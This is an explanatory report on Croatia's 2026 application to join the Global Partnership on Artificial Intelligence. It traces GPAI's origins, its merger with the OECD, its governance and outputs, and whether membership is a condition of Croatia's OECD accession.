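# Croatia's application to join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence

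## What Croatia applied to join, and why the OECD is involved

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a body of governments and experts that promotes the responsible development and use of AI. Its secretariat is based at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 countries that sets mostly non-binding standards for economic and public policy. In January 2026 the government of Croatia, which belonged to neither body, decided to seek membership of GPAI and authorised its Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation to send the OECD a letter of intent. This step was publicly presented as one of the conditions for Croatia's entry into the OECD. Croatia was not on the OECD's list of GPAI members in July 2026. According to *Nova odluka Washingtona, SAD blokirale ulazak Hrvatske u OECD* (2026),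 a report in the Sarajevo daily Oslobođenje on 8 December, the United States was blocking Croatia's entry into the OECD.

### The partnership

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI in June 2020, and in July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI. It had 46 member countries plus the EU by mid-2026, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. More than 500 specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society do research, run pilot projects and give policy advice through GPAI. It does not pass laws, or license or inspect AI systems. After its ministerial meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, GPAI (2026) described its core mission as championing AI that is human-centric, good for growth and well-being, and safe, secure and trustworthy.

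GPAI's members are currently all 38 OECD countries plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, so a country can join GPAI without being in the OECD. If Croatia entered the OECD but stayed out of GPAI, it would be the only OECD member outside the partnership. That makes a link between the two applications easy to understand, though it does not prove that one is a formal condition of the other. The draft decision that went to the cabinet, Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Prijedlog odluke o davanju suglasnosti za pristupanje Republike Hrvatske Globalnom partnerstvu* (2026), includes the ministry's explanation, which does not mention OECD entry.

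Only four of the EU's 27 member states are missing from the list. They are Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania. Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania are also negotiating to join the OECD.

In writing about the EU's AI Act, "GPAI" also stands for "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. An official who mentions "GPAI obligations" almost certainly means the duties of companies that develop such models. The partnership is unrelated to these duties and places no obligations on companies.

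### The OECD and its rules of entry

Governments use the OECD to compare policies and agree on standards, on subjects from corporate governance to population ageing. Since the OECD was created in 1961, its members have produced around 460 substantive legal instruments, which vary considerably in legal force. A Decision of the OECD Council, the governing body on which every member has a seat, binds all members except those that abstained when it was adopted. An international agreement binds the countries that are party to it. The text on AI that matters for Croatia's application is a Recommendation, which is not legally binding.

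Adherence is a country's formal statement that it accepts one of these instruments. Countries outside the OECD can adhere too. When the OECD (2024) announced a revision of the AI Recommendation in May 2024, it counted 47 adherents, nine of which, including the EU, were not OECD members. Malta, which is not in the OECD, had to adhere to the AI Recommendation before it could join GPAI, because adherence is the first of GPAI's entry conditions. In February 2026, Malta's Ministry for the Economy announced in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) that the country's application had succeeded.

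The Croatian draft translates the OECD's wording a little loosely. The OECD asks applicants to commit to the values in the Recommendation "by adherence thereto", and it uses "adherence" to mean a formal act. In the ministry's Croatian version, a country shows its commitment by observing those values, which a government could claim to do without any formal act.

Accession is the much longer process of becoming an OECD member. OECD committees review the candidate's laws and practice, each in its own field, and the members then decide whether to admit it. Oslobođenje reported in December 2026 that, according to the government, Croatia had brought its policies into line with 272 OECD legal instruments and completed the reviews by 21 of the 25 committees and all 26 subcommittees.

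Both bodies admit new members by consensus, so a single member's objection can block a candidate. An objection can take effect well before the final vote on membership, as the American objection to Croatia did. Večernji list's *SAD blokira ulazak Hrvatske u OECD, iza svega stoji Trump* describes a trade committee still waiting for American consent to Croatia, Bulgaria and Romania. Penić (2026), in *Potvrđeno Jutarnjem*, attributes the objection to Washington's wider policy towards the EU and not to any technical criterion.

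The United States is also a member of GPAI, so in principle it could block Croatia there too. The December reports concern only the OECD, and Malta's admission to GPAI is weak evidence that the dispute has not extended there. According to Oslobođenje, the American block dates back to March 2025, yet Malta, also an EU country, joined GPAI eleven months later without a US veto. But Malta is only one case, and it is not a candidate for OECD membership.

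In the letter of intent, Croatia tells the OECD Secretariat that it wants to join GPAI. The letter opens the procedure but does not make Croatia a member. At this stage, the OECD asks interested countries only for an email expressing their interest. The Secretariat reviews it and may then invite the country to fill in an application form explaining how it meets the entry conditions. The country may also be invited to GPAI meetings while its application is pending. The existing members see the form as the applicant submitted it and decide by consensus. If they agree, the country becomes a member once it has exchanged letters with the OECD.

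GPAI's *Frame for the Letter of intent*, a template from before the merger, gave the letter more content. It set out the principles of the OECD AI Recommendation and stated that GPAI members agree to adhere to them. The procedure has since changed, but an applicant's main commitment is still to that Recommendation.

### The OECD AI Recommendation

The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. In June 2019, the leaders of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation.

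The Council has revised the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, which now covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The revision added "content" to the list of possible outputs, alongside predictions, recommendations and decisions, so that the definition clearly covered generative AI, which writes text or makes images. On 3 May 2024 the Council made more substantive changes, with new wording on disinformation, misuse, the safe shutdown of systems and the environment.

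The first half of the Recommendation consists of five principles. They address everyone with a part in AI, companies as well as governments:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by extending what people can do, reducing inequalities and protecting the natural environment.
2. Respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. This takes in fairness, non-discrimination, privacy, data protection and labour rights, and it requires safeguards such as human oversight. Since 2024 it also covers false information that AI amplifies, with the proviso that freedom of expression must not suffer.
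3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, also at work. Anyone whom its output harms should get enough information to challenge it.
4. Robustness, security and safety. A system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. If it threatens to cause undue harm, people should be able to override it, repair it or take it out of service.
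5. Accountability. Those who build or run a system answer for its proper functioning, according to their role. They should keep its data and decisions traceable and manage its risks at every stage, from design to retirement.

The second half contains five recommendations to governments:

1. Invest in AI research and development. Governments should consider long-term public funding, encourage private money, and support open-source tools and open datasets that are representative and respect privacy.
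2. Foster an inclusive ecosystem for AI, which in practice means access to data, computing power, networks and know-how.
3. Shape a policy environment in which AI can move from the laboratory into use. The text suggests controlled settings where developers can test systems, a review of existing rules, and co-operation between countries so that their rules fit together.
4. Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, with training throughout working life and support for those who lose their jobs to AI.
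5. Co-operate internationally, by sharing knowledge, developing common technical standards and measuring AI in ways that allow comparison between countries. Joining a body like GPAI is itself one way of acting on this point.

A government that adheres agrees to promote and implement the principles, and to carry out the five recommendations in its national policy, with special attention to small and medium-sized firms. The OECD says its Recommendations "are not legally binding", but it calls adherence a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to meet it.

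The Recommendation's wording would make it hard to enforce even if a court had the power to do so. Governments "should consider" public investment and should promote co-operation between jurisdictions "as appropriate", so it is hard to say what would count as a breach. The Recommendation also sets no penalties and has no complaints procedure. A Croatian refused a loan by an algorithm could not win a case by citing the third principle, and would have to rely on EU or Croatian law.

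The OECD relies on reporting rather than enforcement. Its Digital Policy Committee must report to the Council on how the Recommendation is working by May 2029, five years after the last revision, and at least every ten years after that. In the first such report, the OECD (2024) assessed how adherents were implementing the Recommendation and collected their views on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It concluded that the Recommendation had become a significant reference for national policymaking. However, the OECD was judging its own instrument, and governments can refer to a text without changing their policies because of it.

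An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but a candidate country has more reason to follow one than an existing member does. A member that neglects a Recommendation risks some embarrassment in a report. Croatia has had to show a series of committees that its policies match the OECD's instruments, binding or not, and any dissatisfied member can withhold its consent to Croatia's accession. If the AI Recommendation is among the 272 instruments in the government's count, which seems likely, Croatia has a strong practical reason to follow it throughout the accession process.

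The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a regulation. AmCham Croatia's *Ubrzanje usvajanja umjetne inteligencije u Hrvatskoj* explains that it is in force in every member state and places obligations on AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Act binds Croatia whether or not the country joins GPAI or the OECD.

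## The partnership from the 2018 proposal to its work in 2026

In 2018, Canada and France proposed a scientific panel with its own centres in Montreal and Paris. By the time Croatia asked to join in 2026, GPAI had become, for most practical purposes, the OECD's forum on AI policy with eight additional countries.

### From panel to partnership, 2018 to 2020

Technology ministers from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, took up the international governance of AI at their 2016 meeting in Takamatsu, Japan. Canada held the group's presidency in 2018. On 7 June that year, just before the leaders' summit, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), an assessment of GPAI from the Washington think tank Brookings,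 they modelled their proposal on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which sums up the state of climate research for governments.

Canada and France presented the panel's mandate at a G7 conference in December 2018. According to the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, and its analysis would "guide AI policy development". Under the French government's draft plan for the organisation, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, participating countries would also commit to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. GPAI kept little of this in its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which applied in the last years before the merger. Under those rules, projects should do no more than help inform members' policymaking, and membership creates no legal obligations.

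At the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, every member except the United States supported the panel. The US government worried, among other things, that the panel would conflict with the OECD's framework, Bloomberg (2020) reported. White House officials also feared it would harm American technology firms, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020). Brookings adds that US relations with the Canadian and French governments were strained at the time, and that both governments saw the panel as a check on the American free-market approach.

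In October 2019 Macron went ahead without the Americans and announced two centres of expertise, one in Montreal and one in Paris under Inria, the French national institute for computer science. He also announced that the OECD would host the secretariat. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* gives this chronology.

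Concern about China changed the American position. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs, had warned that a US refusal would help Beijing, and by May 2020 the Trump administration was making much the same case for joining. Michael Kratsios, then the US technology chief, said China could not become a member because it did not meet the group's principles, Fox News reported in *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*. According to Brookings, the administration was also behind the change of name from "panel" to "partnership", because it did not want any association with the IPCC and climate change. The Americans supported the OECD as host and suggested the OECD AI Principles as the foundation, so the OECD link that now matters to Croatia is partly an American contribution.

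The G7's technology ministers launched the partnership at a virtual meeting on 28 May 2020, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). On 15 June, all fifteen founding members issued the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, 2020). The founders were the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia. Slovenia, Croatia's northern neighbour, was therefore a member for four years before the merger. Its experts worked in GPAI's groups on responsible AI, data, and innovation, according to the Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI*.

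### Working groups, centres and projects

The founders set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They also asked the experts to study how AI could help with COVID-19. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and Inria supported the other two. In December 2023 the members chose a third centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo, for work on generative AI.

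About 150 experts were taking part by March 2024, as individuals rather than as representatives of a country or an employer. Of the 33 GPAI experts on innovation and commercialisation in 2023, 18 had a background in industry, ten in science and three in government (GPAI, 2025).

Experts and government representatives each held six seats on the Steering Committee, which drew up the work plan for approval by a Council of all member governments. If anyone on the committee objected, it decided by a two-thirds majority. Under its rules, GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI and putting the agreed principles into practice. It was not to develop high-level norms or policy, or to work on national defence.

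Membership nearly doubled in under four years, reaching 29 by March 2024, counting the EU. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had joined by December 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The ministers welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye at their November 2022 meeting in Tokyo, in a declaration that the French news site ActuIA reproduced.

The projects were mostly small and practical. The data governance group published a first version of its framework in November 2020. Two years later the responsible AI group's projects included work on pandemic resilience and AI for drug discovery. GPAI (2022) described the drug discovery project as a set of recommendations to governments on how to create good conditions for open research into new medicines and new uses for old ones.

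CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, kept the most detailed accounts. Its *Activity Report* (2025), which covers the period to March 2024, lists 28 projects, some of them GPAI's and some the centre's own. They had produced 50 deliverables, 34 of which CEIMIA classed as real-world applications. The centre had put more than C$3.5 million into starting projects and obtained a further C$7.7 million from outside, mostly from the British and Singaporean governments. Britain paid for work on data justice (fair treatment of people in the collection and use of data) and data trusts (arrangements for managing data on other people's behalf), and for a database to support carbon neutrality. Singapore put C$1.5 million into a demonstration of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use each other's data without exposing it.

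### Criticism of the first four years

CEIMIA's executive director, Sophie Fallaha, reported that the centre had met or exceeded its targets. The centre was assessing itself, though, and many of its indicators count things like partnerships, conferences and social media posts. The indicators also include adoption of the results by governments or companies, but the published totals are for projects, money and events. These totals show that GPAI was active, which is compatible with Brookings' much harsher verdict that it suffered from "a dearth of useful outputs".

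Brookings' explanation starts with a disagreement over GPAI's purpose. Many experts believed that they would recommend policy, because the 2018 mandate had promised that the panel would guide it. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that policy belonged to government officials, meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. These governments' view prevailed in the written rules, but according to Brookings the confusion frustrated experts and reduced GPAI's visibility.

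The two-centre structure created a different grievance. Because the centres in Montreal and Paris organised the working groups, two countries in effect oversaw all the substantive work, and other members felt that GPAI was not theirs. The 2022 rules partly addressed this complaint by letting a member, with the Council's approval, support a particular project through its own national AI institute.

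The partnership was short of money throughout. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and the resulting uncertainty led to high staff turnover. Brookings also says that governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. CEIMIA's accounts suggest that this is slightly overstated, since Britain and Singapore paid for projects in Montreal, but two donors are a narrow base for a partnership of 29. In Tokyo, the ministers responded with a common pool of project funds, which the secretariat would administer and members would again fund voluntarily.

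The overlap with the OECD was perhaps the hardest problem to solve from inside GPAI. While GPAI's experts argued about their role, the OECD's own network of experts worked on a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way to track incidents. Brookings argues that this record attracted experts who wanted their work to have an effect. GPAI's rules required each working group to invite the OECD to take part, to avoid duplication. Yet members were paying for two sets of experts and two sets of meetings on the same subject, with both secretariats in the same building in Paris.

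An essay from the Belgrade-based think tank CIRSD, written when GPAI had 29 members, was more favourable, calling it perhaps the international AI organisation with the strongest support from states. Brookings considers the growth in membership an impressive diplomatic achievement and GPAI's most demonstrable success. However, successful recruitment gives little indication of whether anybody used GPAI's results.

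China's absence was deliberate, at least on the American side. The drawback is that practices agreed in GPAI do not reach one of the two leading AI powers. China has also promoted a body of its own, the subject of *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). Brookings argues that small groups of like-minded countries work quickly, avoid gridlock and can prepare the way for broader agreements. The OECD AI Principles are its best example, because the G20, which includes China, took up principles drawn from them in 2019. A country that did not help draft a text may therefore still accept it.

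A related objection concerns poorer countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) criticises the spread of frameworks such as GPAI's and the OECD's without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, and warns that this could widen existing inequalities. Brookings thought the merged partnership, with members on six continents, was diverse enough to escape such criticism, but Senegal is its only African member.

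### The merger of July 2024

The secretariat worked at the OECD under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023, which forced the members to act. Their negotiations on a replacement failed, and they extended the arrangement by six months to give themselves time. Ministers meeting in New Delhi that December still promised, in a declaration that GPAI published, to strengthen its "independent and unique identity".

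A working group of initially 18 members then met five times between January and May 2024. It offered the members a choice between keeping the existing structure but moving the secretariat out of the OECD, and creating a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council's working-level representatives chose the joint body on 7 March and approved the detailed terms on 26 June, four days before the extension ran out. The concept note containing those terms, GPAI (2024), remains the basic document on how the partnership works. It lists lower costs and less duplication among the gains, so the members had by then accepted at least part of the critics' case. Ministers announced the merger at the New Delhi summit of 3 and 4 July.

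Before the merger, every GPAI publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD. Since the merger, approved publications have carried both logos. One secretariat at the OECD serves the whole partnership, and the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations apply. In their Belgrade declaration of December 2024 (GPAI, 2024), the ministers confirmed that the official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

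The finances became simpler and more secure. Each member previously owed an equal share of the secretariat's budget, which was EUR 54,000 a year by 2024. If all 29 had paid, the total would have been about EUR 1.6 million. The secretariat now relies mainly on the OECD's core budget, to which all OECD countries contribute anyway. Only members outside the OECD pay a separate fee, of EUR 20,000 a year, and eight such members pay EUR 160,000 in total. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars annually, so the non-OECD members pay only a small fraction of what the work costs. The three centres still depend on their own governments for funding.

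The OECD and GPAI gave the number of countries in the merged partnership as 44. The sum is as follows:

- All 38 OECD members came in, whether or not they had belonged to GPAI.
- Six GPAI countries were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

The EU also takes part but does not count as a country. GPAI had 28 member countries before the merger, and if six of those were outside the OECD, 22 were inside it. The other 16 OECD countries therefore entered GPAI without applying. Malta and Saudi Arabia have since raised the total to 46, though the Korean outlet DigitalToday still gave 44 in its report on the February 2026 Council meeting.

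Croatia would probably have to apply to the partnership even if it joined the OECD, because the automatic entry of those 16 countries appears to have been a single event at the launch. The July 2024 declaration, GPAI (2024), refers to "all current OECD members", and under the concept note other countries may join by consensus on agreed conditions.

The most important rule change for Croatia is that admitting a new member now requires consensus. Under the 2022 rules, the ministers could admit a country by a two-thirds majority if someone objected, so no single government could keep a candidate out. The consensus rule came with the merger in July 2024, and only since then has the United States been able to veto Croatia's entry into GPAI.

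### Who sits where, and who decides

An application like Croatia's goes to the Plenary, the main working body, where all members have equal standing whether or not they belong to the OECD. The Plenary adopts the work programme and budget, approves reports for publication and decides on new members. It meets at least twice a year and held its fifth meeting at the OECD in June 2026. Members can also decide in writing between meetings, so they can admit a candidate without waiting for the next session.

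The Council brings together the same members at ministerial level. It gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions, including the admission of new members. The Plenary's chair also chairs the Council and normally pays to host it, which is one GPAI cost not included in the fee. Korea and Singapore share the chair in 2026. According to the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, the ministers adopted four declarations between 2022 and 2024, one in Tokyo, two in New Delhi and one in Belgrade.

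A Steering Group prepares proposals between Plenary meetings, as often as once a month. It includes interested member countries, the EU, representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community, the three centres, and the co-chairs of the expert groups. All of them can put items on the agenda, but the group makes no decisions. The experts held half the votes in the old Steering Committee, whereas their co-chairs now have a voice in the Steering Group and observer status in the Plenary. The merger thus took away the experts' formal share of power, though it gave them more direct access to the officials who make policy.

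The expert community combines GPAI's former expert group with the OECD's network. Its experts serve no fixed term. Member governments nominate experts, and the Secretariat can invite others to fill gaps in discipline, region or gender balance. A Croatian specialist could therefore take part by invitation even if Croatia did not join, but Croatia could nominate experts only as a member.

CEIMIA in Montreal, Inria in Paris and NICT in Tokyo each have a seat on the Steering Group and observe the Plenary. Their job is to test, pilot and expand projects. They may also run projects outside the agreed work programme, under a related brand and with their own money, after giving members three weeks to comment. In May 2026, for instance, CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) publicised a workshop on future tools for governing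 AI. Every member may also designate national AI institutes to take part in the expert community. These are public or non-profit research bodies that can help carry out projects in their region.

Observers in the Plenary include the business, union and civil society representatives, and may include other countries and organisations such as UNESCO if the members agree. Members and observers can both speak, but only members can withhold consent to the budget, the work programme, a report or another country's application. Members can also chair the partnership, and their nationals would be eligible for jobs in the Secretariat under the concept note. Membership may make little day-to-day difference to a small country, since most of the discussion is open to observers, but it matters much more on the rare occasions when a government wants to prevent something.

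### What GPAI produces now

In Belgrade in December 2024, the ministers named topics for future work ranging from employment, intellectual property and environmental effects to farming, biotechnology and the gap between rich and poor countries. The plan that the Council discussed on 20 February 2026 was more concrete. According to GPAI's summary, it included live data on computing capacity and AI investment, analysis of AI agents, more open-source tools in a catalogue for trustworthy AI, and a study of AI in agriculture. It also included more tracking of public policy through the OECD's Policy Navigator. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes the Navigator as a database with entries from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Most of these are OECD products. GPAI can now list more achievements than it could in 2023, but some of the items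 would very likely exist without it.

The Hiroshima reporting framework is the output aimed most directly at companies. It comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Brookings counted 53 countries in the wider group that supports the process, several more than GPAI has. To take part in the framework, organisations answer questions about how they manage risks and govern their AI systems, and the OECD publishes the answers in a common format so that readers can compare them.

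In May 2026 the OECD launched a second, streamlined version, partly to make participation easier for small and medium-sized firms. It is open to companies that develop models, build applications on other firms' models, or use those models. Since the participants are organisations rather than states, a Croatian firm would not obviously need its government to be in GPAI to file a report.

In *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD article of September 2026 that gives their own views, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter discuss whether the exercise adds anything to the AI Act for a firm in the EU. They draw on a comparison by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. It found that 80 per cent of the framework's questions concern requirements that EU rules also cover, and that 58 per cent of those align strongly or partly. Ségerie and Salter call the overlap substantial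 and welcome it because a company can reuse its evidence. Together, however, the figures mean that a little under half of all the questions align with EU rules at least partly, so a company would still have a fair amount of new writing to do.

The overlap also makes the framework's effect hard to isolate. A developer that tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release may do so because of the Hiroshima code, because EU law requires it, or because it always did. Evidence that the framework changed anything could come from a company that introduced a practice so that it could report it, or from one whose reports improved while its legal duties stayed the same. Ségerie and Salter argue that public reporting brings transparency and lets firms compare themselves with their peers. That is plausible, and comparison may well put pressure on the laggards, but it is an argument about what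 should happen. A voluntary scheme also tends to attract the organisations with the best practices to show.

The AI Policy Toolkit is for governments. In February 2026 the Council still described it as something to develop with countries and regions outside GPAI. By autumn the OECD was offering a version on its website in which users map their country's AI policies, identify priorities and look up examples from elsewhere. It should be most useful to governments with few AI specialists, and it fits the ministers' stated wish that countries outside GPAI should benefit from the work. The toolkit is too new for there to be much evidence of whether it has changed how governments write their national strategies or laws.

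The OECD has also built an index that measures countries' progress in carrying out its AI Recommendation. An index can affect governments in a way that a toolkit cannot, because ministers dislike doing badly in a public comparison. But the index measures progress regardless of its cause, and an EU country's score may improve mostly because of the AI Act.

Much of this work is public, so Croatia can already use it. Membership would let the government help choose the next projects and approve their results, and nominate experts to work on them.

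## Croatia's OECD bid up to 2025, and whether it requires joining the partnership

Croatia had been trying to join the OECD for nine years when it asked to join GPAI. If OECD entry requires GPAI membership, there should be some trace of that requirement in the roadmap the OECD gave Croatia, the advice of the committees that reviewed the country, or what Croatian officials said about the reviews.

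### From the application to the last reviews, 2017 to 2025

Croatia began co-operating with the OECD in 1993, as Foreign Minister Gordan Grlić Radman recalled in N1's *Roadmap for Croatia's accession to OECD adopted* (2022). Prime Minister Andrej Plenković applied for membership on 25 January 2017, according to the Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs' *State Secretary Lucić*. On 25 January 2022, the OECD Council decided to open accession discussions with Croatia, Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Peru and Romania. It did the same for Indonesia and Thailand in 2024, according to the Croatian Ministry of Finance's *Croatia and OECD*, which makes eight candidates in all.

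According to the OECD's *Croatia*, the invitation allowed work on a roadmap to start only if Croatia confirmed that it shared the values, vision and priorities in two OECD statements from 2021. A political promise was enough to meet this condition. The government set up a Negotiating Group on 18 February 2022, with Grlić Radman as chief negotiator.

On 10 June 2022, ministers at the OECD's annual meeting adopted roadmaps for five of the six countries, all except Argentina. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, handed Croatia's to Grlić Radman the same day. A roadmap sets out the terms, conditions and process for joining, and lists the committees that will review the candidate. If the OECD had a formal condition about GPAI, it would most likely appear there. The formal process began in July, and on 27 October 2022 Croatia submitted its initial memorandum, in which a candidate assesses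 itself against the OECD's standards.

In the Total Croatia News interview *Gordan Grlić Radman*, the chief negotiator conceded that in 2022 Croatia had accepted the fewest OECD legal instruments of the six candidates. He argued that this ranking mattered only before the talks, when the OECD was assessing how closely each country already worked with it. Once the talks began, he said, progress depended on the number of committees that gave a positive evaluation, and Croatia led on that measure. Zdenko Lucić, a state secretary at the foreign ministry, made the same claim, but both men were helping to run the negotiation they were judging.

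Some of the reviews required years of preparation. For the one on foreign bribery, Croatia first had to join the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, which it did in October 2023. It became a party to the convention against bribery in international business in January 2024. In December 2025, it held a discussion in the group that the ministry called successful in *Croatia successfully concludes discussion in OECD Working Party on Bribery*. The ministry said the group gives its opinion at the final stage of accession, after the candidate has carried out the key recommendations on its laws and institutions.

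Plenković said the OECD needed two economic surveys of Croatia before it could make a final decision. Croatia presented the second in Paris in October 2025, and Croatia Week's *Croatia takes key step towards full OECD membership* called it "a mandatory prerequisite" for accession. The responsible OECD committee discussed the draft on 14 October.

The expected date of entry became vaguer as the reviews advanced. In December 2024, speakers at a conference in Zagreb said that Croatia aimed to join in the first half of 2026, according to Hina's *Conference* (2024). Hina's *Political decision on Croatia's OECD membership in 2026, says Cormann* (2025) reported that Cormann, speaking in Dubrovnik the following July, said he believed a political decision could come during 2026. Lozancic's *Plenković expects Croatia to join the OECD next year* (2025) reported Plenković's announcement on 9 December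 2025 that Croatia had met the requirements in 20 of the 25 committees and 25 of the 26 subcommittees, and that he expected to complete the process in the next year. Oslobođenje later reported that the American block had by then been in place for nine months.

### How a committee review works

The Digital Policy Committee is the OECD committee most likely to have raised GPAI with Croatia, because it is responsible for the OECD AI Recommendation. Its review follows the same steps as the other committees' reviews.

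The candidate starts with an initial memorandum, in which it states its position on each of the OECD's legal instruments. The candidate can accept an instrument outright, accept it but ask for time to put it into practice, accept it with reservations, or reject it. The instruments on digital policy include Recommendations on AI, privacy, broadband networks and the protection of children online.

The committee checks this self-assessment by sending the government a questionnaire, and OECD staff may follow up with further questions or a visit. The Secretariat then writes a background report, which gives the member countries' delegates a common basis for discussion. The OECD has published its background report for the Employment, Labour and Social Affairs Committee's review of Croatia. The stated purpose of the in-depth reviews is to let the Council make an informed decision on Croatia's accession.

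Next, the candidate's officials appear before the committee to answer delegates' questions. If the subject is AI, they might have to explain how their government funds research, who supervises the use of AI in public services, or what part the country plays in international work. The committee then usually makes recommendations, and the government reports back, sometimes more than once, on what it has done about them. The committee closes its review with a formal opinion to the Council.

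Such an opinion assesses whether the candidate is willing and able to carry out the OECD's legal instruments in that field, and how its policies and practices compare with the best among OECD members. The Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs' *First meeting of Negotiating Group for Croatia's OECD Accession* reports that Grlić Radman described the work ahead in much the same terms at the meeting.

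GPAI could hardly come up under the legal instruments. Under the AI Recommendation, governments should co-operate internationally, but they do not have to join a particular body. The comparison with members' best practice is much more open-ended. Every OECD country has taken part in GPAI since July 2024, so a delegate could have pointed out that Croatia does not, and the committee could have advised it to apply.

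A committee's advice carries more weight than the word suggests. Grlić Radman stressed that a candidate's formal acceptance of an instrument is not enough, because the committees check compliance again themselves. A committee can also keep its review open until it is satisfied with the response. A Croatian official might therefore call a committee's recommendation a condition, although the roadmap contained no such requirement.

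### Minister Habijan's GPAI meeting

The ministry's involvement with GPAI seems to date from February 2025, almost a year before the government's decision. Its minister, Damir Habijan, attended a meeting that the ministry described in *Minister Habijan attends meeting on joining Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The ministry didn't say when or where the meeting took place, but it was most likely GPAI's ministerial meeting in Paris on 9 February 2025, the day before the AI Action Summit opened there.

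Paris seems likely, because Habijan was there with Plenković for the summit, according to the ministry's *Minister Habijan from Paris*, and the GPAI meeting was open to many countries outside the partnership. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* reports that ministers from EU and OECD countries attended alongside those of GPAI's 44 member states, and that France had invited 20 further states. An earlier, lower-level meeting is also possible.

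Habijan said that Croatia "strongly supports the key points included in the future vision of GPAI" and that it looked forward to chances to contribute more actively. Neither the quotation nor the ministry's summary around it mentions the OECD. In an interview with the Croatian broadcaster RTL during the summit, he said that Croatia would sign the summit's declaration on AI. He also argued that legal rules on AI should encourage innovation.

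The ministry's summary of the meeting listed four aims of GPAI: international co-operation on research and policy, responsible AI, innovation that deals with risks such as bias and disinformation, and stronger governance. The explanation that the ministry attached to the draft decision in January 2026 listed the same aims in the same order and in very similar words. The ministry's public case for joining had barely changed, and neither document gave OECD entry as a reason.

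Bogdan Ivan, the Romanian minister responsible for the economy and digitalisation, was much more forthcoming at the Paris meeting. He said that OECD accession was Romania's next national objective on the global stage, and that taking part in the GPAI meeting was "another important step in this direction". He also said that Romania was at the table where decisions are made, which overstated its role, since it attended as France's guest and had no vote in GPAI. Outsourcing Today did not report that Romania had applied for membership.

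Ivan's remark shows that at least one candidate's government saw GPAI as useful for its OECD bid. However, he called attendance at a meeting a step towards accession, which does not necessarily mean that joining GPAI was required. He was also speaking to a domestic audience, which gave him good reason as a minister to connect the trip to Paris with a national goal.

### Is GPAI membership a condition of OECD entry?

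It is unclear who first called GPAI membership a condition of Croatia's entry into the OECD, or in what exact words. The claim could mean that the OECD would formally refuse to admit Croatia until it joined GPAI, that a committee recommended joining during a review, or that GPAI membership comes with OECD membership, because all OECD countries have been in GPAI since the merger.

The date of the roadmap is strong evidence that joining GPAI was not a formal precondition for Croatia's OECD membership. In June 2022, GPAI was still separate from the OECD, and at least 16 OECD members did not belong to it. The OECD is unlikely to have required Croatia to do something that so many of its own members had not done. It could have added the requirement after the merger in July 2024, but the requirement would then probably apply to the other candidates too.

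The record of the eight OECD candidates does not suggest that joining GPAI is a general requirement. Only Argentina and Brazil were on the OECD's list of GPAI members in July 2026. Both had joined well before the merger, and Brazil joined before its OECD talks began. The other six candidates, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand, were not on the list. The two countries that GPAI has admitted since the merger, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are not OECD candidates.

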